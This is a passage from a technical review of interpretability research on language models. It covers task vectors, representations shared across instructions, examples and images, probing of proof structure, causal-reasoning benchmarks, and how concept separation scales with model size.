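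With 4, 8 or 16 different offsets, these vectors lay almost exactly on a line, in order of size. One direction accounted for more than 99.9% of the variance. If **t**₁ and **t**ₙ are the vectors for the smallest and largest offsets, *k*₁ and *k*ₙ, then a mixture

(1 − *β*)**t**₁ + *β***t**ₙ

should make the model add (1 − *β*)*k*₁ + *βk*ₙ. It usually did, and the expected answer was nearly always among the top three. So the vectors aren't just labels for memorised tasks, because the positions between them are meaningful too.

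When Hong and colleagues used 32 offsets spaced one apart instead of three apart, the line became a small helix. Odd and even offsets formed two separate arcs, and the model's accuracy fell to about 90%. On a helix, unlike on a line, the shift from "add 1" to "add 2" differs from the shift from "add 20" to "add 21", so an edit worked out for one offset may fail for another.

The line shows how the model arranges tasks relative to one another, but not whether the model separates the task from the number it is adding to, because averaging over many prompts removes most of that number's effect. A task with two parameters is a more informative test of factoring. Hong and colleagues trained a model to continue paths around rectangles of varying width and height, and the task vectors formed a smooth two-dimensional surface. In a factored code, a change in width would shift the vector in the same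 direction at every height, but they didn't report whether this happens.

### Instructions and examples

People can give a model the same task by writing "give the opposite of each word" or by listing pairs of opposites. If the model has a single representation of the task, both prompts should produce it.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, built function vectors from short written instructions and compared them with vectors built from examples. In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy on queries without instructions or examples from below 20% to above 50%. The two kinds of vector came mostly from different attention heads. The 20 most important heads for each kind of prompt had seven in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and four in the 8-billion-parameter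 Llama 3.1 models. Two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is small but larger than chance would produce.

The two sets of heads weren't interchangeable either. Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors, choosing the heads with one kind of prompt and taking the activations from the other. Accuracy mostly fell less when they used the instruction heads with activations from examples than when they did the reverse. A single shared mechanism would not explain this asymmetry.

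Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which suggests that they carry different information. In some models, however, adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so part of the gain comes from a stronger intervention.

Davidson and colleagues also found that instruction vectors were much more effective in models trained further after pretraining, for example to follow instructions. Vectors from examples worked in base models too. So how a model turns a written instruction into a task seems to depend at least partly on this later training, not on scale alone.

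Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable result in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They converted the output of each attention head into the vocabulary words closest to it and looked for heads whose words describe the task. For the antonym task, some heads gave "opposite" and "reverse". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of these heads were the same whether the task was given by instructions or by examples.

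Yang and colleagues tested whether the heads do the same job when the task is given by instructions as when it is given by examples. They averaged the heads' outputs over one kind of prompt, scaled them up, and patched them into prompts that didn't state the task. Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects, while outputs from a related task didn't work. Patching recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. One head produced words for cities when the task was to name a capital and words for companies when it was to name a product's maker, so the task is encoded in the head's output rather than in which head is active.

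Both teams studied Llama 3.1 8B, so most of the difference probably comes from method. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by their average effect across all tasks and kept the top 20, so a head that narrowly missed one list didn't count as shared. Yang and colleagues chose heads separately for each task and used a lenient criterion: a head qualified if one of its top ten words described the task in at least a tenth of the prompts. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) notes that different definitions of task vectors sometimes lead to contradictory results. Both findings could be right if the model has a shared signal for what the task is but uses partly different components to get from the prompt to the answer.

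Yang and colleagues use the shared signal to explain why small changes in wording matter so much. Accuracy on the same set of antonyms could differ by a factor of four between prompts. Prompts that failed activated fewer of the shared heads, and activated them more weakly, and strengthening those heads repaired some of the failures. At least on simple tasks, then, some of the sensitivity to wording may come from a common representation that is too weak, rather than from several disconnected ones. This matters for the evidence for fracture because Sheppard and colleagues cite GPT-5's sensitivity to wording as a sign of poorly organised representations.

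### Text and images

The query in the capitals task can also be a picture. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, took task vectors from text examples and inserted them into models as they processed pictures with no stated task. They used six tasks, including naming a country's capital or the colour of a food. The table gives average accuracy. Always giving the most common answer would score 14%.

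| Model | Text examples in prompt | Vector from text examples | Image examples in prompt | Vector from image examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 18% | 32% | not tested | not tested |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9% | 31% | 18% | 20% |
| Idefics2 | 18% | 51% | 43% | 31% |

Task vectors from text examples transferred to images in all three models, and worked better than vectors from image examples. When the text examples were in the prompt instead, the models often just described the image. The task vector must have been available in those runs too, but the models evidently didn't apply it to the image.

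In LLaVA and Idefics2, vectors from the original text-only language models worked about as well as vectors from the combined models. Both models therefore probably inherited their task representations from those language models and kept them largely intact through training on images. Inheritance can't be the whole explanation, because Mantis-Fuyu learned to handle text and images together from the start.

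In a two-dimensional map of Idefics2's activations, the task vectors grouped mainly by task, while the activations for the examples stayed divided into text and images. This is the pattern we would expect if the model separated perception from task, at least at the depth mapped. The exception was that the vectors for naming a food's colour and naming its flavour weren't well separated. Luo and colleagues suspect this is because colour and flavour are correlated. That would fit the theory of factored representations, which predicts clean separation only for independent factors.

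Nikankin and colleagues found that vision-language models use different circuits for the same task on text and images. This finding is compatible with the shared vectors if the vector specifies the task and partly different components carry it out for each kind of input.

### Tasks that don't fit in one vector

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed only if it brings the model close to its accuracy with examples and above its accuracy without them. Some simple tasks fail this test. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 one-word tasks on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Vectors worked well for 12 of the tasks, but not for counting the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. On those two, a vector from 32 examples recovered less than half of the model's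 accuracy with the examples in view, at all three sizes. The same two tasks were difficult in Qwen3 models.

Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to track a changing state, which it may not condense into one vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. This might help explain the difficulty, because such a vector would act much like a single blended example, and some rules are hard to convey with one example.

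The vectors also work only at certain points in the prompt. Li and colleagues could make the model perform a task by copying the activation at the colon just before an answer, but activations from most other formatting tokens didn't work reliably. A linear probe could still identify which of the 14 tasks the prompt showed from the activation at almost any point. This is another case in which information can be read from the activations without the model using it. The probe may have detected the words in the prompts rather than the task, though, because translation prompts contain French words and prompts about capitals contain the names of countries.

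A vector can change which answer a model ranks highest without making the model give that answer. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) describes two vectors trained for Idefics2, a context vector and a readout vector. On two sets of questions about images, the context vector alone raised the share of prompts for which the model ranked the correct answer highest among the possible answers by 10 and 14 percentage points. But the model produced the correct answer for only 0.3% and 10.5% of prompts, because its most probable next token usually wasn't an answer. Adding the readout vector mostly fixed this. Choosing the right answer and being ready to answer seem to be partly separate, though both are part of "the task". Since the researchers trained these vectors, the result shows that the model can respond to them but doesn't show that it produces them by itself.

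Most of the evidence for a movable task representation comes from tasks that take one word and return one word. Li and colleagues found that, in longer tasks, models spread the representation over several tokens when they had to track a state or chain subtasks. In some cases, a vector represented only one subtask and lost its influence when the model moved on to the next. Models also represented a task differently when it was part of a larger one than when they performed it alone. A monitor that checks for the representation of a task performed alone could therefore miss the same task inside a longer one.

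## Causal and logical structure: inside the model and in its answers

In a task with several steps, some steps depend on others. To work out that the red cube falls when a block is removed, a model has to infer that the cube has lost its support. Interpretability researchers have looked for a graph of these dependencies in models' activations. Others have tested whether models' answers distinguish causation from correlation. The two lines of work are hard to combine because, so far, the research on activations mostly concerns logic, while the research on answers mostly concerns causation.

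### Reading a proof off the activations

Zhong and colleagues took their main set of problems from ProofWriter, a collection of invented facts and rules with known proofs. One problem lists facts about several people, including that Fiona is cold, and asks whether Fiona is nice. The proof that she is nice takes five steps: cold people are green, green people are young, people who are green and young are smart, smart people are red, and people who are green and red are nice.

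Each statement about Fiona is a node in the dependency graph. The researchers tried to recover three properties of the graph:

- Depth is a statement's position in the argument, counted along the longest route to the conclusion. "Fiona is cold" has depth 0, "Fiona is green" has depth 1 and "Fiona is nice" has depth 5.
- Distance is the number of steps on the longest route between two statements. "Green" and "nice" are four steps apart.
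- Adjacency is whether an arrow joins two statements directly. "Green" and "nice" are adjacent despite being four steps apart, because the last rule uses "green" again.

To get an activation for a statement, they gave the model the facts and rules followed by that one statement, and averaged the activations at one layer over the statement's tokens. The input contained no proof. If *z* is this average, the probes for statements *u* and *v* are

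depth of *u* ≈ *w*₁ · *z*ᵤ,

distance ≈ *w*₂ · |*z*ᵤ − *z*ᵥ|,

adjacency score = *w*₃ · |*z*ᵤ − *z*ᵥ|.

The bars make every entry of the difference positive, and another function turns the adjacency score into a probability. These are rank-1 probes, meaning each reduces thousands of numbers to one, so they have little capacity to solve the puzzle by themselves.

In the open model Qwen3-14B, all three probes worked best around layer 25 of 40. They clearly beat the three baselines that Zhong and colleagues tested. Showing the model only the statement, without the facts and rules, gave a weak signal. Replacing the activations with simple features of the words gave a weaker one, and shuffling the correct labels gave almost none.

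These baselines rule out some trivial explanations, but none keeps the facts and rules while removing the reasoning. "Fiona is cold" appears word for word among the facts and the conclusion "Fiona is nice" doesn't, so a model that only detected repeated sentences would separate the given facts from the conclusions. An untrained network of the same design, or the same facts with different rules, would be a stronger control.

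The pattern across layers is harder to explain by repetition. The depth of statements near the start of a proof was easiest to read from earlier layers, and the depth of later statements from later layers, as if the model were working through the steps in order.

The input also left out the question, so the activations in this test probably encode how many steps it takes to derive a statement rather than the statement's relevance to the question.

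To rebuild a whole graph, Zhong and colleagues took the deepest statement as the conclusion and pointed every possible arrow from the shallower statement to the deeper one. They gave each remaining statement its most probable outgoing arrow, then added an arrow between any other pair that passed thresholds for distance and adjacency. In one example, the method recovered five of the six true arrows from the best layer. Across the test problems, its recall was higher than its precision, so it tended to add arrows that the proof doesn't contain.

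The three successful probes are not three separate pieces of evidence, because depth alone predicts most of the graph. In the test problems, an arrow joins 90% of the pairs that are one level apart and only 8% to 11% of those two to five levels apart. Joining every pair whose true depths differ by one level would therefore find about 82% of the arrows. The model may encode little more than how far along the argument each statement comes, which would be useful but much less than a stored graph.

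The same procedure worked on school arithmetic problems, for which GPT-5 mini had built the graphs from worked solutions. Probes generally scored higher on these than on the logic problems, but so did the baselines that used only the statement or its words. The researchers report no test of whether a probe trained on logic works on arithmetic. If one did, it would suggest that the model represents dependence in a common way, separately from the subject matter.

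### Larger models and longer answers

Zhong and colleagues then repeated the reconstruction at successive points in the models' written reasoning. For Qwen3-14B, the graph was similarly readable at the start whether or not the final answer was correct. As the reasoning continued, the graph became steadily clearer when the answer was correct but hardly changed otherwise.

They also compared five sizes of Qwen3. The graph stayed hard to read in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, and became only modestly easier to read in the 1.7-billion model. In the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, it was easier to read from the start and kept getting easier as they wrote, with larger models mostly doing better. Larger models also did better among four from other families, though these differ in much more than size.

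Part of this trend may come from the text the models write. Larger models write correct derivations more often, and once a model has written one, it can read the proof from its own text. This can't be the whole explanation, because the larger Qwen3 models were already ahead before they had written anything. But their activations also contain more numbers for a probe to use. More importantly, the comparison shows only that the graph becomes more readable with size. A readable graph can still overlap with everything else in the activations, and nobody measured whether the directions for depth or adjacency moved further away from those for content.

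### Steering towards the correct proof

Zhong and colleagues tested whether the structure affects the answer by altering the structure. They let Qwen3-4B write the first 384 tokens of its reasoning. Then, wherever it had mentioned a statement from the proof, they changed the activations in layer 21 to move the probes' predictions towards the correct graph. Each change was at most 0.1% of the size of the activations. The model then continued writing, and in some runs the researchers made further changes after 1,024 and 2,048 tokens.

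They did this on 121 problems that the model had originally got wrong and 121 that it had got right, with three runs of each.

| Changes to the activations | Correct on failed problems (of 363) | Correct on solved problems (of 363) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 332 |
| One | 63 | 331 |
| Two | 71 | 336 |
| Three | 73 | 334 |

The gain is probably not due to chance. With three changes, every set of runs improved from 15–17 correct answers to 24 or 25, and the researchers had chosen their settings on other problems. Even with these changes, the model failed in 80% of the runs on problems it had originally got wrong.

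They compared steering only with leaving the activations alone. They report no controls that made random changes of the same size or steered towards a wrong graph. The random control is important because each problem has a true-or-false answer, so anything that disrupts the reasoning behind a wrong answer tends to produce the right one. There are two reasons to doubt that disruption explains the gain. It should also have harmed the solved problems, but steering didn't harm them. And a random change this small might do little more than alter which words the model happens to pick, and the 47 successes without steering already include that kind of luck.

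A more serious problem is that the researchers used the correct proof to compute the change. The altered activations therefore contain information about the solution that the model may not have had, such as which statement comes last. The experiment shows that the model can use information supplied along these directions, but not that it relies on them when it reasons without help. It would be more convincing to show that a wrong graph makes the model fail problems it would otherwise solve.

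A test of factoring would also need to measure whether editing the structure of an argument leaves the meaning of each statement unchanged, just as the red-to-blue edit should leave the cube a cube. The table counts only final answers, so it doesn't show whether the steering did this.

### A graph of concepts in GPT-2

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) tried to find a graph without starting from a known proof. They gave GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) 300 questions from each of three reasoning benchmarks. A sparse autoencoder broke down the activations in one middle layer into 256 concepts, 13 of them active for each question. For each benchmark, the researchers took the 64 most often active concepts and fitted a sparse acyclic graph that predicts each concept's activity from the others'.

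They then picked the concepts with the most outgoing arrows, set each to zero, and measured how much the concepts downstream changed. The average effect was 5.65 times that of randomly chosen concepts, compared with 2.48 times when they picked the most active concepts.

Meherab and colleagues set the concept to zero in a table of GPT-2's stored activity and used the fitted graph to compute what would follow. They never changed anything in GPT-2 itself, so this was not a causal test of the network, although it looks like one. The score describes the graph, which can score well whether or not GPT-2 works that way. The choice of targets also helps the score, since a random concept often has no outgoing arrows and so has no effect by definition.

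Each arrow comes from activity in a single layer, averaged over the whole prompt, so it mainly shows that two concepts tend to vary together. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that a linear graph from one layer is a crude picture of a transformer. By their own count, the prompts from the LogiQA benchmark were close to zero words long, because the text was stored in separate fields. If GPT-2 received those prompts, the highest of the three scores came from almost empty inputs. The study is at best a proposal for how to draw such graphs, and it provides little evidence about whether a model contains them.

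### A workspace that reasoning shares

If reasoning had its own subspace, removing that subspace should harm reasoning and leave most other abilities intact. Something like this happened in an experiment at Anthropic. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and looked for internal representations of things that a model could put into words.

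Their method finds a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. A small change to the activation *h* at layer *ℓ* and position *t* alters the final activations at that position and at every later one. Averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts, the effect is the matrix

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,t′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,t, for *t′* ≥ *t*.

Multiplying *J*_ℓ by the model's output matrix gives, for each token, the direction that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. The researchers define the J-space as the set of activations they can build from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

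The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, yet it strongly influences what the model reports. In one test, researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, which held 6% to 7% of the variance, and a part outside it. Replacing the inside part with that of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap in the outside part.

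The J-space also holds intermediate results. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, the directions for "arithmetic", "nine" and "seven" became prominent in successive layers, though none of these words appeared in the output. Gurnee and colleagues report that a model with its J-space suppressed still writes fluently but has difficulty with more complex internal reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, such a model also still recalls simple facts and uses correct grammar.

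So reasoning depends on a small part of the model's activity, and many other abilities can do without that part. But it isn't reserved for reasoning. In the examples, it holds the content of a picture (a face), the kind of task ("arithmetic") and the result of a calculation. Perception, task and reasoning all use it, which is nearly the opposite of each having its own place. The study separates content that the model can report and use flexibly from content that it processes automatically.

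The J-space isn't an ordinary subspace either. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the tokens' directions may together span the whole residual stream, but only a limited number are strongly active at once. A researcher therefore can't use a projection like the one in the colour patch formula, and has to search for the few directions that best fit an activation.

The study does give some support to factoring on a smaller scale. Anthropic reports that once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. Similarly, in the two-step puzzles, attention heads carried a country in a form that worked with different questions. Another experiment shows that the model may use a property without loading it into the J-space. When asked to continue a passage, the model correctly supplied an adjective, but "adjective" wasn't prominent in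 the J-space unless the question was about parts of speech. An experimenter who found no trace of a property in the J-space could easily and wrongly conclude that the model had ignored it.

### Why a proof is not a causal model

All this evidence about reasoning concerns arguments, calculations and recalled facts. An argument can run from effect to cause, as with the cube found on the floor, or involve no causes at all. The Fiona problem includes both the rule "nice people are green" and the rule that green and red people are nice, so a proof can run in either direction, depending on what the reader already knows.

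Removing a premise is also different from changing the world. The same problem includes the premises that another person, Erin, is cold and that she is green. Deleting "Erin is cold" removes one argument for her being green, but she is still green because that is a premise too. If being cold made people green, warming her up might change her colour. Evidence about causal reasoning therefore has to come from questions about causes, and so far nearly all of it comes from the models' answers.

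### Causal questions about recent news

A model may answer a causal question correctly from memory. Many texts say that smoking causes cancer, for example, and a model can repeat this without any reasoning. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish between recalling causal knowledge from training and deriving causal relationships that are new to the model. They suggest that the models they studied do little more than recall.

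To test this, they collected BBC and Guardian articles published from January to April 2024, after the training data of all four models ended. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned the articles into an easy set and a hard set of questions about causes and effects. Both sets used the same articles, but the hard set included invented cause-and-effect pairs among the wrong answers. The table shows accuracy when the models answered directly.

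| Benchmark | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (texts from before 2011) | 75.2% | 93.7% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| e-CARE (texts from before 2020) | 68.4% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| CausalNet (generated by ChatGPT) | 67.3% | 85.7% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| Recent news, easy | 61.6% | 71.5% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
| Recent news, hard | 56.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

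All four models did worst on the recent news. Chi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how recent the texts are, but the benchmarks differ in other ways. The easy and hard sets use equally recent texts, yet the change in how the questions were written still lowered the models' scores by five to seven points. Three of the four models also did better on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE, the reverse of what recency alone would predict. A benchmark written by GPT-3.5 Turbo may also contain questions with wrong or debatable answers, which would lower every model's score.

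An additional check adds little evidence that the text was new. The researchers measured the probability that the two Llama models gave to the least likely words in each benchmark, and took high probability as a sign of new text. High probability usually suggests the opposite, because models tend to give higher probability to text they saw in training. The publication dates are better evidence that the articles were new.

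Chi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the limit. A language model predicts each word from earlier words, and the order of words often differs from the order of causes. That is true, but it doesn't restrict what a model can infer. "The road is wet because it rained" puts the effect first, and a model can learn that "because" introduces the cause. The transformers trained on synthetic sequences learned to track hidden states that never appear in the text, so predicting words in order doesn't prevent a model from representing what produced them.

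### Explaining away

A better way to rule out recall is to ask about causes the model could not have memorized and look for a pattern that association alone would get wrong, such as explaining away. Suppose the cube is on the floor, and someone may have taken the block away or bumped the table. These two causes are independent, and each has a prior probability of 20%. Either one alone makes the cube fall 80% of the time, and there is a 10% chance that it falls for some other reason.

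A standard formula for combining such causes is the leaky noisy-OR,

*P*(fall) = 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *m*₁)^*C*₁ (1 − *m*₂)^*C*₂.

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the strengths of the causes (0.8 each), *b* is the background chance (0.1), and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are 1 if the corresponding cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The cube falls with probability 0.10 if neither cause is present, 0.82 if one is and 0.964 if both are.

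Before anyone looks at the cube, the probability that someone took the block is 20%. Seeing the cube on the floor raises it to 47%. If we then learn that someone bumped the table, it drops to 23%, because the bump already accounts for the fall. If we learn instead that nobody bumped the table, it rises to 67%. The amount of explaining away is the difference between the last two figures, about 44 percentage points.

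Reasoning by association would give the opposite result. Bumped tables and missing blocks both occur with fallen cubes, so evidence for one would seem to support the other. A second check is whether learning about the bump leaves the probability of a missing block at 20%, as it should when nobody knows whether the cube fell.

Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, compared four models with 48 students on problems of this form about weather, economics and society. GPT-4o explained away most strongly, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the students, who did so only weakly. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro wrongly judged that one cause made the other more likely. They also violated the independence of the causes more than the students did, and Claude violated it least.

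The models' answers varied more with the subject matter than the students' did, which suggests that the models drew partly on knowledge of subjects such as economics. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) therefore replaced the variables' names with random ten-character strings. They tested more than 20 models, with and without written reasoning, and sometimes added irrelevant sentences.

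Most of the models showed stronger explaining away than people and treated the causes as independent. Irrelevant text weakened both patterns, and written reasoning largely restored explaining away. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in nearly the same way under all eight combinations of conditions. Recall can hardly explain that, since no training text contains information about what "u8jzPde0Ig" causes.

Another comparison, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025), found explaining away in 27 of 30 models, 24 of which exceeded the human level. It puts the human level at zero, but Dettki and colleagues put it at about 0.1, so the size of the gap between models and people is uncertain.

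Stronger explaining away isn't necessarily better reasoning, because these problems don't specify how reliable the causes are and so have no single correct number. When Dettki and colleagues fitted the noisy-OR formula to the answers, the results suggested that most models treated the stated causes as nearly sufficient and other causes as rare. People allowed more for causes that the text didn't mention. If the causes of the cube's fall always worked and nothing else could make it fall, explaining away would rise from 0.44 to 0.80. Reading the prompt literally is therefore enough to produce a strong effect, but it could work poorly when unmentioned causes are common.

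The formula fits most models' answers well with only a few parameters, and it also fits people's answers. A good fit describes a system's outputs without showing how the system produces them, so it does not show that the network stores those parameters.

A fully factored code also has trouble with explaining away. Once the cube has fallen, such a code would hold 47% for the missing block and 47% for the bump, with no link between them. Learning that the bump happened would raise its probability to 100% but leave the missing block at 47%, when it should fall to 23%. A model that explains away must either keep the link between the causes or recompute the answer from the text. A transformer can recompute it in these experiments because every observation is in the prompt. The results are therefore compatible with factored storage but are not evidence for it.

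### Interventions and counterfactuals

Explaining away requires a model to judge what probably happened. Causal models must also predict the effects of an action and work out what would have happened if things had gone differently. *METER* (2026) tests models on three levels: discovering causes, predicting the effects of interventions, and reasoning about counterfactuals. For the cube, example questions are "What made the cube fall?", "What will happen if someone takes the block away?" and, after the fall, "Would the cube have fallen if nobody had touched the block?"

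GPT-5 scored about 93, 82 and 72 on the three levels, while people's accuracy averaged 95.8%, 92.8% and 91.0%. GPT-5 was therefore close to people at identifying causes but almost 20 points behind on counterfactuals. Models trained to reason at length lost less at the higher levels than models trained mainly to follow instructions, even when both did about equally well at identifying causes. Larger models generally scored higher, but the effect of size varied by level.

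These are among the newest models with published results on such tests, but companies have since released stronger ones, so the gap may have narrowed. Together with the random-string experiments, the scores make it implausible that recent models only repeat causal statements from their training data. They also suggest that skill at one kind of causal question doesn't fully carry over to the others. It should carry over if a model used one reliable causal model for every question.

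Reasoning models' better answers to counterfactual questions could come from writing out steps and reading them back, with no change in how the models store causal structure in their activations. This makes it harder to infer from a model's answers how it represents causal structure internally.

### What robust behaviour implies

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent whose decisions stay good under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The theorem seems to allow us to infer internal structure from behaviour, without any probes.

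The agent in the theorem makes a decision, and its score depends on that decision and on variables in the environment that the decision doesn't affect. Someone then intervenes on the environment, and the agent chooses again, knowing about the intervention. Its regret is the gap between its expected score and the best possible one. If the regret is zero for every mixture of interventions on single variables, the agent's choices are enough to work out the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that influence the score. If the regret is small, the choices give an approximate model, with errors that shrink as the regret does. The theorem covers almost all environments of this kind, provided that no single decision rule is best under every intervention.

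The cube shows how choices can reveal a causal model. An agent bets on whether the cube will fall and wins one point if it is right. An experimenter takes the block away with probability 1 − *q* and otherwise glues the cube in place. If removing the block makes the cube fall with probability *p*, the cube falls with probability (1 − *q*)*p*, and "fall" is the best bet when this probability is above one half. Suppose a perfect agent switches its bet at *q* = 0.375. Then 0.625 × *p* = 0.5, so *p* = 0.8, and the experimenter has learned the effect of an intervention from the agent's bets alone.

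The experimenter never looks inside the agent. The theorem shows that the causal model is implicit in the agent's decisions, but it does not show how the agent stores it. A huge table listing the right decision for every intervention would satisfy the theorem, although it has no activations. A network that encoded colour, support and task jointly would also satisfy it if it made good decisions. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a separate subspace for causal structure.

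It also isn't clear that language models meet the theorem's conditions. Training on a fixed collection of text rewards good predictions about that collection, while the theorem requires nearly optimal decisions under a vast range of interventions. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits predicted them almost perfectly and still produced wrong laws of force, so accuracy in familiar conditions can be a poor guide to how a model behaves in unfamiliar ones. GPT-5's lower score on interventions than on discovering causes is another reason for doubt. Benchmark scores don't measure regret, but a model that gets nearly a fifth of intervention questions wrong is some way from the near-perfect agent for which the theorem's guarantee is tight.

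## Whether the structure grows with model size

Most of the evidence so far comes from models of a single size. Few researchers have repeated the same measurement at several sizes, which is necessary to test whether separation grows with scale.

"Emerge" can mean that a structure arises without anyone training for it, or that it appears only once a model is large enough. Neither implies the other. Shai and colleagues found that small transformers separated five factors that nobody had labelled, so this kind of structure can arise without a large model. If a developer rewards a large model for separating labelled concepts, the separation isn't spontaneous.

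### Gradual trends, jumps and scoring rules

Suppose a researcher measures how cleanly models of several sizes represent colour separately from shape. If the score improves by a similar amount with every tenfold increase in size, the separation develops gradually. If the score stays flat over a wide range of sizes and then rises steeply within a narrow one, the separation emerges suddenly. Only a gradual trend lets researchers predict a large model's score from the scores of smaller ones.

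A scoring rule can make gradual improvement look like a late jump in ability. Say a task takes ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*. If only a fully correct answer counts, the score is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9 and then 0.98, the score rises from about 3% to 11%, 35% and then 82%.

Cut-offs can also make gradual changes in internal structure look sudden. If a researcher calls two subspaces separate when their overlap is below 0.05, and three increasingly large models have overlaps of 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04, the subspaces seem to separate only at the third size. A claimed jump should therefore also appear on a continuous measure. Results from only two sizes can't distinguish a jump from a gradual trend.

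### Wider models look more orthogonal by default

Larger models usually have wider residual streams, and width lowers the overlap between subspaces whatever the model has learned. Take two subspaces *A* and *B*, each with *k* dimensions, chosen at random in a space with *d* dimensions. A random choice favours no direction, so the average of the projection *P*_B over all choices must be a multiple of the identity matrix *I*. Its diagonal entries add up to *k*, so that multiple is *k*/*d*. Putting this into the overlap measure that Shai and colleagues used gives

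E[Tr(*P*_A *P*_B)] / *k* = Tr(*P*_A · (*k*/*d*) *I*) / *k* = *k*/*d*.

With *k* = 20, the expected overlap is 0.020 when *d* = 1,000 and 0.002 when *d* = 10,000. A researcher who compared the two models would find a tenfold drop in overlap even if neither had learned anything.

This effect persists when a model represents more features than it has dimensions. According to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors is then typically about √(1/*m*), where *m* is the width. Its square is 1/*m*, which matches the formula above for *k* = 1. Quadrupling the width therefore halves the typical cosine, although the model is still in superposition.

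Lower overlap between features is useful to someone editing a model, whatever its cause, but the benefit depends on how many features the model stores. In a model of width *m*, changing one feature affects each of *n* others by about 1/*m* in squared terms, or *n*/*m* in total. If a wider model stores proportionally more features, each pair overlaps less but the total effect stays the same.

Comparing the measured overlap with *k*/*d* isn't enough either, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the activations of a model with 10,000 dimensions vary almost entirely within 200 of them. Random 20-dimensional subspaces of those 200 dimensions overlap by 20/200 = 0.1. A measured overlap of 0.05 is then 25 times the naive baseline of 20/10,000 = 0.002, but only half the realistic one. The baseline therefore has to match the covariance of the activations, meaning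 how much they vary in each direction and which directions vary together. One way to get such a baseline is to shuffle the colour and shape labels, refit the subspaces and measure their overlap.

### Training the separation in

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) contains the most systematic measurements across model sizes. The researchers work at Guide Labs and are testing the company's own method.

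They insert a concept module between a model's last layer and its output. The module rewrites the activation as

*h̄* = *k̂* + *û* + *ε*.

Here *k̂* is a weighted sum of directions for known concepts, *û* is a weighted sum of directions for unlabelled ones, and *ε* is the remainder. An automatic annotator had tagged the training text with more than 33,000 known concepts. The output layer is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts. Training penalises the model for missing labelled concepts, for leaving much in *ε* and for statistical dependence between *k̂* and *û*.

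Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: ordinary next-token predictors and diffusion language models, each with and without the concept module. The diffusion models fill in masked tokens block by block. They trained each family at four compute budgets, with four to six model sizes per budget, and the whole study spans three orders of magnitude of compute. They then compared the trends with Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter diffusion model they trained on 1.35 trillion tokens.

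They tracked four metrics:

- Concept loss is the error in predicting which known concepts occur in a passage.
- Independence loss measures the linear dependence between *k̂* and *û*.
- Concept contribution is the share of the output scores that comes from *k̂* and *û*, with *ε* making up the rest.
- Concept alignment is a rating from 1 to 5, given by a language model, of how well the tokens that a concept's direction promotes match the concept's label.

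All four metrics improved with compute in both families that had the module. For each metric *m*, Madsen and colleagues fitted a curve of the form *m*(*C*) = *e* ± *AC*⁻ᵝ, where *C* is compute and *e* is the value the metric approaches. The trends were smooth, and the curves explained between about half and three quarters of the variation among models. A second fit, which treated the numbers of parameters and training tokens separately, explained 62% to 94%. The table compares both fits for the diffusion family with the values for Steerling-8B.

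| Metric | Better | Improves mainly with | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | Parameters | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | Parameters | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | Both | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Concept alignment | Higher | Tokens | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Independence loss is the metric that comes closest to measuring separation. Madsen and colleagues emphasise that Steerling-8B did better on it than the compute trend predicted. But the model did about two and a half times worse than the prediction from parameters and tokens, which fits the small models better than the compute trend does.

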